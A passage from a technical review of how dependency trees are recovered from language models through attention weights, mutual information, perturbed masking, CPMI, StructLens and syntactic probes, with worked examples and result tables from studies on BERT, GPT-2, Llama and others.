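In the second experiment, Ravishankar and colleagues put a graph-based parser on top of multilingual BERT and trained both together on the gold trees of all 18 languages. They reasoned that if attention still didn't reflect the trees, the model must store syntax in some other way. In most languages, the UUAS of the best head rose by 15 to 30 points, so attention weights can hold much of a dependency tree. But the scores come from the parser's training sentences, so some of the improvement may be memorisation.

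They also trained only one component of the attention mechanism at a time. For English, training only the value vectors brought the best head to 64%, about as high as training the queries and keys together (65%), even though the queries and keys produce the attention weights. Averaged over all heads, training the values brought the most consistent improvement. Values don't affect the weights in their own layer, but they change the hidden states from which the next layer computes its queries and keys.

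Ravishankar and colleagues' parser found about the same share of governors on new sentences whichever component they trained, and also when they kept all of multilingual BERT frozen. The hidden states thus contained what the parser needed, even when no single head's weights formed a good tree. This weakens the case for judging a model's syntactic understanding by its attention weights. *More Room for Language* (2024), for example, compares language models by the UUAS of their best head, assuming that a model with better syntactic understanding should show more of the tree in its attention.

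### Mutual information instead of raw weights

Decoding raw weights assumes that a high weight indicates a link. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Parameter-Free Bayesian Framework for Probing Labeled Dependency Trees*, instead estimate how much an attention score reveals about the grammatical relation between two words. Their measure is mutual information, which for a score A and a label L is

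I(A; L) = Σₗ ∫ f(a, l) log [ f(a, l) / (f(a) P(l)) ] da

where P(l) is the frequency of label l, f(a) describes how often each score occurs, and f(a, l) describes how often it occurs together with that label. The mutual information is zero if the scores have the same distribution for every label.

A simplified example with made-up numbers uses one head, one relation and scores that are either high or low. Among 100 pairs of words, ten are a verb and its object. The head gives a high score to eight of these ten and to nine of the other 90. Without the score, the probability that a pair is a verb and its object is 10%. With a high score it is 8/17, or 47%, and with a low score it is 2/83, or 2%. The mutual information between score and label is 0.16 bits, about a third of the 0.47 bits needed to remove all uncertainty about the label.

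A head can be informative in this sense without giving objects its highest weight. If it gave them unusually low weights, the mutual information could be just as high, but a spanning tree built from the raw weights would leave out the correct edges.

In *IPBP*, the code that ChristLBUPT published with the paper, the first step collects attention scores for each head. The second estimates their distribution for each label with kernel density estimation, which draws a smooth curve through the observed scores, and calculates the mutual information. The last step extracts the tree from posterior probabilities, which are the probabilities of the labels once the scores are known. By Bayes' theorem, for a single score,

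P(l | a) = f(a | l) P(l) / f(a).

The code also includes four baselines. Probeless and IoU require no training, while LFF and V-Network train neural networks. Each baseline replaces the mutual information values with its own matrix and uses the same tree extraction, so the comparison tests how well each method rates the heads. Liu and colleagues applied their method to several open-weight large language models. They report that it compares well with many baselines and, using a much simpler model, can recover more complex trees than earlier approaches.

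The method is "parameter-free" in that it trains no network, but it still learns from labelled sentences. For a model with 1,000 heads and a scheme with 37 relations, it must estimate 37,000 distributions. The label frequencies P(l) also affect the result, though they don't come from the language model. Mutual information alone can't separate grammar from position. A head in which every word attends to the next one has high mutual information with the determiner relation, because English articles often come right before their nouns. Comparing only pairs of words at the same distance would remove this effect.

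### Attention weights and the model's output

An attention head multiplies each token's weight by its value vector, so the weight alone doesn't determine how much the token contributes. A token with a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.09, less than half the length contributed by a token with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 2. Other heads and later layers can cancel either contribution. A tree built from the weights could therefore match the gold tree even if those weights had no influence on the model's predictions.

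Ravishankar and colleagues describe a dispute over whether attention explains a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace argued in 2019 that it doesn't do so faithfully, because attention weights correlate poorly with other measures of a word's importance and very different weights can lead to the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that year that attention can't be separated from the rest of the model in this way, and that the alternative weights performed poorly when tested properly. They considered attention a plausible explanation, but not the only one.

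Changing a head's weights can show whether the head matters. Sashida and colleagues selected the tenth of GPT-2 XL's heads that best linked verbs to nouns like "chair" in the earlier example, and in those heads they spread each word's attention evenly over the preceding words. They left the weight on the first token unchanged, because left-to-right models often give that token much of their attention in any sentence. Accuracy on BLiMP, a test in which the model should prefer a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one, fell by 1.35 points. Doing the same to the heads that best linked verbs to prepositions lowered it by 4.81 points. Both drops were larger than those from flattening randomly chosen heads. Flattening the second group had a greater effect even though the links those heads track aren't edges in the gold tree, so a head's agreement with the treebank is a poor guide to how much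 the model depends on it.

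## Trees built from vector similarity and from changes in prediction

Researchers can hide one word from the model and measure how much the model's output for another word changes, instead of reading attention weights. They can also measure distances between hidden states directly, without a trained map like the structural probe's. Both methods give a score for each pair of words, and researchers can build trees from these scores without annotated sentences.

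### Perturbed masking

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbed Masking*, measure the impact of one word on another by running BERT twice. For the impact of "chef" on "was" in the chef sentence, the steps are:

1. Mask "was" and record the vector that BERT computes at its position.
2. Mask "chef" as well, and record the vector at the position of "was" again.

If the vector hardly changes, BERT made little use of "chef" when predicting "was". In general, the impact of word j on word i is

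f(xᵢ, xⱼ) = d( H(x∖{xᵢ})ᵢ , H(x∖{xᵢ, xⱼ})ᵢ )

where x∖{xᵢ} is the sentence with word i masked, H(…)ᵢ is BERT's vector at position i, and d measures the difference. Wu and colleagues tried two versions of d. "Dist" is the Euclidean distance between the two vectors. "Prob" is the drop in the probability that BERT gives to the original word.

They decoded the scores with both Eisner's algorithm, which produces only projective trees, and Chu-Liu/Edmonds. They supplied the gold root to every method, including the baselines. The table shows UAS on newspaper sentences of up to ten words and on the English sentences of a parallel Universal Dependencies treebank, which are longer on average.

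| Method | Short newspaper sentences | Parallel treebank |
|---|---|---|
| BERT with random weights | 16.9% | 10.2% |
| Each word attached to the next | 49.5% | 35.0% |
| Dist, Chu-Liu/Edmonds | 51.5% | 33.2% |
| Prob, Eisner | 52.7% | 34.1% |
| Dist, Eisner | 58.6% | 41.7% |

Only Dist with Eisner's algorithm clearly beats the chain on both sets. Without the algorithm's restriction to projective trees, Dist scores below the chain on the parallel treebank. Part of the gain from Eisner's algorithm would appear even with random scores.

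The margin over the chain is wider on measures that ignore direction. On the parallel treebank, UUAS was 52.1%, against 39.9% for the chain. Wu and colleagues found that some of the attachments that disagreed with the gold trees were valid under another convention. In "It closed on Sunday", their method makes "on" the governor of "Sunday", while the gold tree makes "Sunday" the governor of "on".

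Wu and colleagues conclude that BERT has learned a syntax of its own. The mismatches alone can't establish this, because a poor method would also produce them. In a more relevant test, they gave the trees to a network that judges the sentiment towards one aspect of a product or restaurant, such as the salads in "I hated their fajitas, but their salads were great". The network gives more weight to words that are close to the aspect in the tree. On laptop reviews, its accuracy was 76.0% with BERT's trees, 76.1% with trees from a trained parser, and 75.2% with linear distance (counted in words) instead of a tree. On restaurant reviews, all three accuracies were between 81.0% and 81.2%. BERT's trees were thus about as useful as the parser's, but neither was much more useful than linear distance.

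The method can also be applied to longer stretches of text. Wu and colleagues masked whole clauses in scientific abstracts, and the resulting trees had the correct governor for 34% of the clauses, compared with 41.5% when each clause was simply attached to the previous one.

### Mutual information between words

Hoover and colleagues use the same double masking to test a hypothesis about language, namely that words which help to predict each other tend to be grammatically linked. Their score is the contextualized pointwise mutual information (CPMI):

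CPMI(wᵢ; wⱼ) = log [ p(wᵢ | W₋ᵢ) / p(wᵢ | W₋ᵢ,ⱼ) ]

Here W₋ᵢ is the sentence with word i masked, and W₋ᵢ,ⱼ is the sentence with both words masked.

Their example sentence is "That theory is realistic", and the probabilities here are made up. If BERT gives "realistic" a probability of 0.02 when it can use "theory" and 0.005 when it can't, the ratio is 4 and the CPMI is 2 bits. If revealing "theory" raises the probability of "is" from 0.5 to 0.9, the ratio is 1.8 and the CPMI is 0.85 bits. The Prob measure uses differences instead of ratios, which reverses the order, with 0.015 for "realistic" and 0.4 for "is". It therefore gives higher scores to words that are easy to guess.

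As shown earlier, CPMI trees score no higher than a chain of neighbours on *Wall Street Journal* text. Neighbouring words account for 49% of the gold edges but 72% of the edges in BERT-base's projective trees. Models differ greatly in which gold edges their trees recover. BERT-large's trees contain 81% of the gold edges between neighbours but only 13% of the longer ones, compared with 10% for random projective trees. XLNet-base's trees contain 66% of the edges between neighbours and 25% of the longer ones. Hoover and colleagues suggest that XLNet makes more use of distant words because it learns to predict the words of a sentence in random order.

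XLNet-base also does fairly well on some relations. It finds 47% of direct objects, compared with 21% for the chain. It also finds 43% of the links between a verb and a dependent clause without its own subject, as in "wants to leave", compared with 7% for the chain. But among words that aren't neighbours, no model finds more than half of the edges for any relation.

Hoover and colleagues tested several explanations for the low scores other than a weak link between prediction and grammar. One possibility was that the words' meanings obscured the grammar, so they trained a small classifier to predict parts of speech from the model's output and computed CPMI over those. BERT-base scored 48%, about the same as before, while XLNet-large fell from 41% to 32%. Another was that the models lacked a bias towards syntax, but a recurrent network trained to reconstruct parse trees scored 45%, against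 44% for an ordinary one. The trees were also no better for sentences that a model predicted well. When the researchers trained a BERT from scratch, UUAS peaked after 100,000 steps, although the model's predictions kept improving until about a million.

In other languages, the method does even worse relative to the chain. With multilingual BERT and projective trees, CPMI beat the chain in six of twenty languages, by at most four points (in German). It scored fourteen points lower than the chain in Japanese and Thai.

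Hoover and colleagues conclude that statistical dependence, as these models capture it, is a poor predictor of linguistic dependency. But BERT's hidden states contain much syntactic information that CPMI doesn't reveal, since the structural probe recovers about four in five edges from them. The Dist version of perturbed masking also has a higher UUAS than CPMI on the English part of the parallel treebank (52% against 43%), though the two figures come from different versions of BERT. Dist compares whole vectors, which can change in ways that don't affect the probability of the original word.

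### Averaging over possible words

CPMI depends on the two specific words in the sentence. In "John saw Mary", revealing "saw" may hardly change the probability of "Mary", since "Mary" can be the object of many verbs. But if the verb were "ate" or "read", very different objects would be likely. The object position therefore depends strongly on the verb position, even though the CPMI between "saw" and "Mary" may be low.

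In *On the Inductive Bias of Masked Language Modeling*, Zhang and Hashimoto (2021) therefore average over the pairs of words that could fill the two positions, which gives the conditional mutual information. They get these pairs from BERT by Gibbs sampling. They mask both positions, draw a word for the first from BERT's predictions, draw a word for the second given the first, and repeat. They then average the pointwise scores of the sampled pairs and build a maximum spanning tree from the averages. The table shows UUAS on 389 newspaper sentences of up to ten words.

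| Source of the tree | UUAS |
|---|---|
| Random trees | 28.5% |
| Mutual information without the context | 33.9% |
| Conditional, for the actual words only | 52.4% |
| Chain of neighbours | 54.1% |
| Klein and Manning's unsupervised parser (2004) | 55.9% |
| Conditional, averaged over possible words | 58.7% |

The context matters because words that share a topic often occur together without being grammatically linked. "Goal" and "referee" do this in texts about football, so a score that ignores the context will tend to join them. If the other words already reveal the topic, "referee" adds little to the prediction of "goal". Zhang and Hashimoto prove that the topic can inflate the conditional mutual information by at most 2H(Z | rest), where H(Z | rest) is the uncertainty about the topic Z given the rest of the sentence. They also prove that a model with more accurate predictions gives a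 closer estimate of the true conditional mutual information. Neither result concerns grammar, so the evidence for a link to syntax comes from the results in the table.

Trees built from the averaged scores contain links that a chain misses. On a larger set of sentences, they contained 43% of the edges between coordinated words, against 8% for the chain, and 59% of the edges to direct objects, against 30%. They did worse than the chain on edges between the parts of compound numbers (51% against 93%). In one example, the tree links "or" to "either" instead of to one of the coordinated nouns. "Either" and "or" depend on each other statistically, but the treebank has no edge between them.

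Zhang and Hashimoto take their results as evidence that better measures of statistical dependence can reveal syntax, while Hoover and colleagues are less optimistic. Their measurements agree. Using only the actual words, Hoover and colleagues found 52% for BERT-base on the same short sentences, against 53% for the chain. The two groups disagree about whether a lead of 4.6 points over the chain is large. The comparison with the older parser is also uncertain, because Klein and Manning reported 63.7% for it on the full set of short sentences from this corpus, which would make BERT's trees worse than the parser's.

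### StructLens

Sakajo, Hudi and colleagues (2026), in *StructLens*, build trees from hidden states without any masking and without comparing them to a treebank. They argue that a model's own structure may differ from the one linguists have in mind, so it should be studied from the bottom up. They take the residual-stream vectors h of all tokens after a given layer and define the similarity of tokens i and j as

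Wᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖)

Identical vectors have a similarity of 1, and the similarity falls towards 0 as the distance grows. Sakajo and colleagues allow edges only from an earlier token (the parent) to a later one (the child), because left-to-right models pass information only forwards. They then compute the maximum spanning tree for each layer.

Under this constraint, each token simply gets its most similar predecessor as its parent. The proof is short. Every token but the first needs exactly one parent, which must come earlier. Any such choice of parents produces a tree, because going from child to parent always leads to an earlier token and so ends at the first one. The total weight of the tree is

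Σᵢ W_Pa(i),i, summed over i = 2, …, n

where Pa(i) is the parent of token i. Each term depends on one token's parent, and choosing a parent for one token doesn't restrict the choice for another. The sum is therefore largest when every term is as large as possible.

Attaching each token to its nearest predecessor never creates a cycle, so a loop that does this would return the same tree as a spanning-tree algorithm. Sakajo and colleagues still run a version of Chu-Liu/Edmonds so that the same code can handle other constraints later.

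The formula for the similarity doesn't matter either, as long as similarity falls with distance, because the method uses only the ranking of each token's predecessors. Sakajo and colleagues chose the reciprocal because the average distance between tokens reaches about 600 in a higher layer of Qwen 2.5 7B, and an exponential such as e⁻⁶⁰⁰ could round to zero.

The constraint affects the tree. Suppose three tokens lie on a line, the first at 0, the second at 10 and the third at 9. Without the constraint, the best tree links the third token to both of the others. With it, the second token has to link to the first, ten units away, even though the third is only one unit away.

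For the same reason, StructLens couldn't reproduce most English dependency trees even if the vectors encoded them perfectly. In the chef sentence, the second "the" has a single edge, to the later word "store", but StructLens would have to attach it to an earlier word. The same is true of "who", so a StructLens tree can contain at most eight of the ten gold edges.

### Measuring contiguity

Sakajo and colleagues have no gold tree to compare against, so they describe the shape of their trees. They consider all subtrees with k nodes, meaning all sets of k tokens connected by edges of the tree. A subtree is contiguous if its tokens form an unbroken stretch of the text. The contiguous subtree ratio is the share of k-node subtrees that are contiguous. The contiguous token ratio is the share of tokens that belong to at least one contiguous subtree.

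They illustrate the two ratios with four-node subtrees in three trees of seven tokens each. In the chain, each token is the parent of the next. In the star, token 1 is the parent of all the others. In the binary tree, token 1 is the parent of 2 and 3, token 2 of 4 and 5, and token 3 of 6 and 7.

| Tree | Four-node subtrees | Contiguous ones | Subtree ratio | Token ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
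| Star | 20 | 1 | 1/20 | 4/7 |
| Binary tree | 6 | 1 | 1/6 | 4/7 |

In the chain, the four subtrees start at tokens 1, 2, 3 and 4, and together they cover every token. In the star, each subtree consists of token 1 and three of the other six tokens, which gives 20 subtrees. Only {1, 2, 3, 4} is contiguous, and it covers four of the seven tokens. In the binary tree, four subtrees consist of tokens 1, 2 and 3 plus one other token, and the remaining two are {1, 2, 4, 5} and {1, 3, 6, 7}. Again, only {1, 2, 3, 4} is contiguous.

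For comparison, the gold dependency tree of the chef sentence has thirteen four-node subtrees, of which four are contiguous: "The chef who ran", "chef who ran to", "ran to the store" and "was out of food". Its subtree ratio is 4/13, or 31%, and its token ratio is 1. A grammatical tree can thus have a token ratio of 1, but a subtree ratio close to 1 means that the tree resembles a chain, which is the baseline without grammar.

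### Layers, shuffled text and training

Sakajo and colleagues computed both ratios for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using a hundred prompts from a multiple-choice test (MMLU) and a hundred from a news summarisation dataset. The ratios rose from the lowest layers to the middle of the network and fell in the higher layers. Subtrees of three and five nodes followed the same pattern.

Position alone could produce this result if the models gave neighbouring tokens similar vectors whatever the text. Sakajo and colleagues tested this by shuffling the input, either token by token or in short groups of words. Shuffling smaller units left fewer contiguous subtrees, so position alone can't explain the middle-layer peak. But shuffling destroys grammar, common phrases and the topic of each passage all at once, so the test doesn't isolate syntax. Sakajo and colleagues didn't compare the contiguous subtrees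 with phrases a linguist would recognise.

Sakajo and colleagues also followed the ratios through the training of OLMo 2 7B, a model with public checkpoints. Small contiguous subtrees became common early, and larger ones appeared later in the middle layers. At layer 18, the ratio for five-node subtrees rose sharply between steps 500,000 and 928,646, while accuracy on MMLU improved less. They describe a two-stage process in which short local links spread across the text and later merge into larger units.

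Part of this order would arise without separate stages. Suppose each token links to the one before it with probability p, independently of the others. Three given consecutive tokens then form a chain with probability p², and five with probability p⁴. If p rose steadily from 0.5 to 0.8, the probability of a three-token chain would rise from 25% to 64%, and that of a five-token chain from 6% to 41%. Larger units would therefore seem to emerge later, even though only p had changed.

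### Comparing and removing layers

Since every layer has a tree over the same tokens, the trees also provide a way to compare layers. Sakajo and colleagues propose three measures:

- Edge-Edit counts the edges that appear in only one of the two trees, with a minus sign so that higher means more similar. The chain and the star above share only the edge from 1 to 2, so their score is −10.
- Tree-Edit is minus the cost of turning one tree into the other by editing nodes. It is slow to compute, and moving a whole branch is expensive because every node in it has to be deleted and inserted again.
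- Cos-Struct averages the vectors of each parent and its children from the bottom of the tree upwards, until one vector remains, and takes the cosine between the final vectors of the two layers.

With Edge-Edit, the layers fall into groups with similar trees. For one MMLU prompt, the groups in Llama were layers 0 to 3 (0 being the input vectors), 4 to 17, and 18 to 32. The model's intermediate predictions for that task also start to be answer letters at layer 18. In Qwen, the last group starts at layer 21 and the answer letters appear at layer 22. The groups were fairly stable across prompts, but groups from ordinary cosine similarity, which compares each token's vector in two layers without using a tree, were at least as stable.

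In a pilot application, Sakajo and colleagues removed about a tenth of each model's layers, choosing the layers most similar to the one before them. They compared their measures with cosine similarity and with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between tokens in one layer with those in another. The table gives the average score over six tasks.

| Measure used to choose the layers | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct |
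|---|---|---|
| No layers removed | 53.8 | 60.8 |
| Cosine similarity | 45.7 | 45.3 |
| CKA | 37.0 | 45.8 |
| Cos-Struct | 50.1 | 45.2 |
| Tree-Edit | 45.8 | 43.0 |
| Edge-Edit | 50.1 | 43.7 |

For Llama, two of the tree measures preserve more of the model's ability than cosine similarity does. Both select layers 23 to 26 for removal, while cosine similarity selects 24 to 27, so the gain comes entirely from removing layer 23 instead of layer 27. For Qwen, none of the tree measures beats cosine similarity on average. Sakajo and colleagues acknowledge that the results are inconsistent across models and datasets.

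### What the links reflect

A StructLens tree summarizes which vectors lie close together, and vectors can be close for many reasons. In the lowest layers, the main reason seems to be token identity. Sakajo and colleagues looked for subtrees that recur across layers, and in Llama's first layers they found one that links six occurrences of "Philadelphia" in a news article. Such links are unavoidable among the input vectors, because every occurrence of a token starts with the same vector, so the distance between them is zero. In layers 4 to 16, a typical recurring subtree is a plain chain through the opening words of the prompt, "The following are multiple choice questions about college".

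The length of the vectors also affects the tree. Suppose most vectors have length 10 and are roughly perpendicular to each other, so that they are about 14 apart. A vector of length 1 is between 9 and 11 from all of them, whatever its direction. Its token becomes the parent of nearly every later token, and the tree looks like a star, although the short vector has nothing in common with the others. Cosine similarity would avoid this because it ignores length. Sakajo and colleagues prefer Euclidean distance because they consider length meaningful, and they leave other measures to future work. Building a tree with each measure for the same layer would show how many links depend on length.

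## What the probe, the words and their positions contribute to the score

A structural probe recovers about four in five edges from BERT-large, but it could recover some of them even if the model did not represent the tree. The probe might learn grammar from its own training sentences. The meanings of the words might indicate which ones belong together. And because most edges are short, a probe that tends to link neighbouring words gets many of them right. Researchers have tested these explanations by changing the probe, the words or the word order and measuring how far the score falls.

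### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to check whether a probe could succeed by memorisation. A control task has the same inputs and kinds of answer as the linguistic task, but its correct answers are random. For parts of speech, each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it in every sentence, so "chef" might always be a preposition and "ran" always an article. A probe can do well only by memorising each word's tag. For dependency edges, each word gets a random rule, such as always attaching to the first word of the sentence or always to the last.

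The selectivity of a probe is its accuracy on the linguistic task minus its accuracy on the control task. Suppose a small probe gets 95% of the real tags right and 70% of the random ones, while a large probe gets 97% and 92%. The small probe has a selectivity of 25 points and the large one only 5. The large probe is more accurate, but its accuracy is weaker evidence about the hidden states, because it does almost as well on tags that have nothing to do with grammar.

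Limisiewicz and Mareček ran a similar test on the structural probe by training it to predict random trees. The probe fitted these far less closely than real trees, even on its training sentences, so memorisation can explain little of its score.

A probe with high selectivity may still have learned real rules of grammar from the treebank. English articles almost always attach to a noun on their right, and a probe could learn this from the words and their positions. A control task contains no such rule, so it doesn't test whether the probe can learn one. To test that, researchers need to run the same probe on vectors without context, as Hewitt and Manning did with ELMo's layer 0.

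### An equally small parser

If probes have to be simple so that they don't learn to parse, it is natural to ask what a simple parser would find. Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, built one by keeping the structural probe's matrix B and changing only the loss. For each training sentence, the parser computes the minimum spanning tree from its current distances and compares it with the gold tree:

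loss = total predicted distance over the gold edges − total predicted distance over the edges of the minimum spanning tree

The loss is zero if the two trees are the same. Otherwise it is normally positive, because no tree has a smaller total than the minimum spanning tree. Training then shortens the gold edges missing from the minimum spanning tree and lengthens the wrong edges in it.

Unlike the structural probe, the parser doesn't have to predict the distance between words that no edge joins. If it assigned a distance of 1 to every gold edge and 2 to every other pair, the minimum spanning tree would match the gold tree, but the distance correlation (DSpr), which compares the order of predicted and true distances, would be imperfect. In the chef sentence, "store" is one edge from "to" and seven from "food", but every word beyond its immediate neighbours would have a predicted distance of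 2, so the correlation for "store" would be 0.70 instead of 1.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues trained the structural probe and the parser on the last layer of multilingual BERT in nine languages. The parser had the higher UUAS in seven of them, by 11.1 points in English, while the structural probe had the higher DSpr in all nine. The parser's correlations were especially low in Japanese and Arabic, possibly because the sentences in those treebanks are longer. When they built trees from the predicted distances and recomputed the distances by counting edges in those trees, the average difference in DSpr fell to 0.0006, in the parser's favour.

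The parser finds more edges but has no real advantage on the recomputed distances. This is possible because some wrong edges change many more distances than others. If a tree for the chef sentence links "was" to "store" instead of "chef", 28 of the 55 distances change. If another tree attaches the first "the" to the wrong word, at most ten change. Both trees have nine of the ten gold edges, so their UUAS is the same.

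The parser has no more parameters than the probe, so extra capacity can't explain its lead in English. The hidden states must contain edges that a linear map can extract but the structural probe misses. This agrees with evidence from White and colleagues' non-linear probe, whose gain in UUAS also came from a change in training. A reviewer objected that a model trained to produce trees can't show whether the hidden states already contained them. Hall Maudslay and colleagues replied that the structural probe learns from the same trees, only converted into distances.

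They tentatively recommend UUAS, which parsing researchers know well, and argue that anyone who proposes a new metric should justify it. But the better choice depends on the claim being tested. UUAS more directly measures whether the hidden states contain enough information to recover the edges. DSpr on the original predictions is more relevant to the claim that distances between vectors match distances in the tree, because vectors that only separate near from far would yield the right tree without matching its distances. With either metric, a comparison between language models is fair only if the probes are trained with the same loss.

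### Sentences with invented words

In "The chef cooked the soup", the meanings of the words alone suggest that "soup" belongs with "cooked". Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, removed such clues by replacing words with pseudowords, which look like English but have no meaning. The idea comes from Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky", where a reader can tell that "slithy" describes "toves" without knowing what either word means.

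They took the test sentences of an English web treebank and replaced the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with pseudowords in the same grammatical form, such as a plural noun or a third-person verb. The other words stayed in place, so each new sentence kept its gold tree. They trained the structural probe and the small parser on normal sentences, using the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, and tested them on both the original and the altered test sentences.

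All three models did worse on the invented words. With the parser, UUAS fell by 15.4 points on average. BERT still scored 20.4 points higher than a baseline that combines context-free word vectors with position vectors.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell measured the structural probe's DSpr and compared it with that of a majority tree. For each sentence length, the majority tree is the one that best matches the most frequent edges between positions in the training data, regardless of the words. BERT's lead over the majority tree shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2's DSpr dropped to 0.580, below the 0.584 of a tree that links each word to the next.

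Hall Maudslay and Cotterell describe the first two changes as reductions of 53% and 77%. The majority tree doesn't use the words and scores the same on both sets, so the probe's own correlation fell by only 0.041 for BERT and 0.057 for RoBERTa. The percentages are large because the original leads were small. The small leads are a reason to doubt DSpr as much as the models, since the majority tree comes within 0.08 of BERT on normal text.

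The drop may occur because the probes rely on meaning, as Hall Maudslay and Cotterell conclude, but the language models had also never seen these words, which a tokenizer is likely to split into unusual pieces. The hidden states may then differ from those the probes were trained on, even if they encode the tree equally well in another form. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell acknowledge that a fair test of the models would include training the probes on such sentences, but they didn't have enough pseudowords to do this. They claim only that existing probes fail to isolate syntax, not that BERT lacks it.

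They also doubt that even a perfect score would show a deep understanding of syntax. A five-word sentence has only 125 possible undirected trees, and some are much more common than others. Choosing a root and giving each edge one of 36 labels raises the number to more than a billion.

### Nonsense made of real words

Arps and colleagues avoid unfamiliar words by swapping real ones to make treebanks of nonce sentences, which are grammatical but nonsensical. They replace a content word with another from elsewhere in the treebank that has the same part of speech, the same relation to its governor and the same relations to its dependents. A verb with a subject and an object is therefore replaced only by a verb that can take both. Rules for each language then correct details, such as changing "an" to "a" before a consonant.

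Human annotators, two each for English and German and one for French, judged a sample of the sentences. They rated 78% of the English, 73% of the German and 87% of the French sentences as grammatical. For an older method that ignores dependency relations, the figures were 36%, 10% and 0%. The samples were small, with 39 English and 30 French sentences.

Arps and colleagues trained DepProbe, which predicts governors and labels, on normal sentences and tested it on both normal and nonce sentences. The table shows the scores on normal sentences and how many points they dropped on nonce ones. mGPT is a multilingual model that processes text from left to right.

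| Model and language | UAS | Points lost | LAS | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT, Arabic | 63.1% | 7.3 | 55.5% | 8.3 |
| mBERT, English | 74.2% | 3.8 | 67.9% | 4.1 |
| mBERT, French | 76.0% | 4.4 | 70.4% | 4.3 |
| mBERT, German | 84.4% | 3.4 | 80.2% | 4.0 |
| mBERT, Russian | 75.4% | 3.2 | 69.2% | 3.1 |
| mGPT, Arabic | 59.5% | 12.6 | 53.4% | 13.5 |
| mGPT, English | 58.9% | 5.5 | 52.2% | 6.5 |
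| mGPT, French | 69.6% | 6.2 | 64.0% | 6.7 |
| mGPT, German | 84.2% | 6.8 | 79.9% | 8.1 |
| mGPT, Russian | 75.6% | 5.4 | 69.6% | 6.0 |
| RoBERTa, English | 70.9% | 3.6 | 64.0% | 4.0 |
| GPT-2, English | 53.1% | 3.6 | 47.1% | 4.6 |

The losses are small for most languages. mBERT keeps 95% of its English UAS, and even mGPT in Arabic, the worst case, keeps three quarters of its LAS. Some of the nonce sentences are ungrammatical, so the loss from removing meaning alone may be even smaller. mGPT loses more than mBERT in every language, probably because it can't use the words that follow. Attachment gets worse by more than labelling does in both multilingual models.

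These losses are much smaller than the 15.4 points for pseudowords, though the two experiments differ in their probes, measures and models. Arps and colleagues found that choosing replacements by part of speech alone, ignoring dependency relations, lowered the scores further. Pseudowords also match only the grammatical form of the words they replace, so part of their larger effect may come from their being unfamiliar or ill-fitting rather than from the loss of meaning. The nonce test is therefore better evidence on meaning, and it suggests that meaning contributes a few points to the score. But nonce sentences keep their articles, prepositions, word classes and word order, so the test can't show whether the probe relies on position.

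### Nearby words

Diego-Simón and colleagues measured how often the structural and Polar probes find an edge. On English web text, accuracy fell as the linear distance between the edge's two words grew, and as the governor's depth in the tree increased. For governors at depth 10, the probes did no better than distances between the raw hidden states, which use no trained map.

In ordinary text, long edges tend to differ from short ones in other ways too. Diego-Simón and colleagues therefore generated 80,000 sentences with controlled structures. Three of these structures contain nouns that compete with the subject for the verb:

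- Prepositional phrases, as in "The mouse by the cat beside the fox moves", separate the subject from its verb.
- Centre embedding, as in "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", places one clause inside another.
- Right branching, as in "The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves", adds clauses at the end and keeps every subject next to its verb.

They also generated simple sentences in which adverbs separate the subject from the verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves". These sentences contain no competing noun, but a linear distance of three words still lowered the probes' accuracy on the subject by about 40 percentage points.

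Depth affects the probes' accuracy separately from the distance between subject and verb. In right-branching sentences, that distance is always the same, but accuracy generally fell with depth and recovered somewhat for the last clause. In centre-embedded sentences, the innermost subject and verb are always neighbours, but the probes found the edge between them less often when there were more clauses around it.

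Within a centre-embedded sentence, however, distance matters more than depth. In the example above, "fox" is next to "protects", "cat" is five positions from "chases", and "mouse" is nine from "moves". The probes did best on the innermost pair, which is the deepest but also the closest together. Raw hidden states did as well on that pair, so success on it is not evidence of a learned syntactic map.

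The results for competing nouns show that the probes also respond to grammar. In "The mouse by the cat moves", both nouns are singular and could agree with the verb, but in "The mouse by the cats moves", only "mouse" can. The Polar Probe found the correct subject more often in sentences of the second kind, although the nouns and verb are in the same positions, so the hidden states must contain information about number that affects the distances. Errors were also more common when the verb didn't agree with its subject. People also make more mistakes with competing nouns and ungrammatical verbs, but Diego-Simón and colleagues consider the similarity superficial, since a single prepositional phrase is enough to mislead the probes.

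Diego-Simón and colleagues found that word predictability had little effect on the probe's accuracy. They measured predictability by surprisal, the negative log probability the model gives a word in its context. In the web text, accuracy hardly changed with the surprisal of either word. In the controlled sentences, it rose slightly with the governor's surprisal and fell slightly with the dependent's. They expect probes to cope better with nonsense than with long or deep edges. The results on nonce treebanks support this more than those on pseudowords do, but neither is a direct test, because a normal sentence with one surprising word differs from a sentence in which every content word is out of place.

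Despite their bias towards short edges, the probes found far more edges in the web text than raw hidden states or a baseline that uses linear distance with a little random noise. The bias may come from the training data, in which edges between neighbours are by far the most common, so guessing a nearby word works well on average when the hidden states leave an edge uncertain. The language models themselves may also represent long edges less accurately, or a linear map may distort a structure that they encode in another way. These experiments can't separate the three explanations.

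### Scores for each relation

An overall UUAS combines easy and difficult relations. In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026), Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues therefore computed the share of gold edges found for each of the 42 relations in the Penn Treebank. They trained the original structural probe separately at many points in each model.

In BERT-base, relations that involve a small set of words in a fixed order score best, such as those between the parts of set phrases like "as well as", or between a passive auxiliary and its verb, as in "was eaten". Objects score better than subjects. Links between clauses, such as the one between "left" and "rained" in "He left because it rained", score worst. The amount of training data doesn't explain the difference. Adverbial clauses and passive auxiliaries are about equally common, with 293 and 286 edges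 in the development set, but are at opposite ends of the ranking. They differ much more in length. Nine in ten passive auxiliaries are within two positions of their governor, while the same share of adverbial clauses are within 17.

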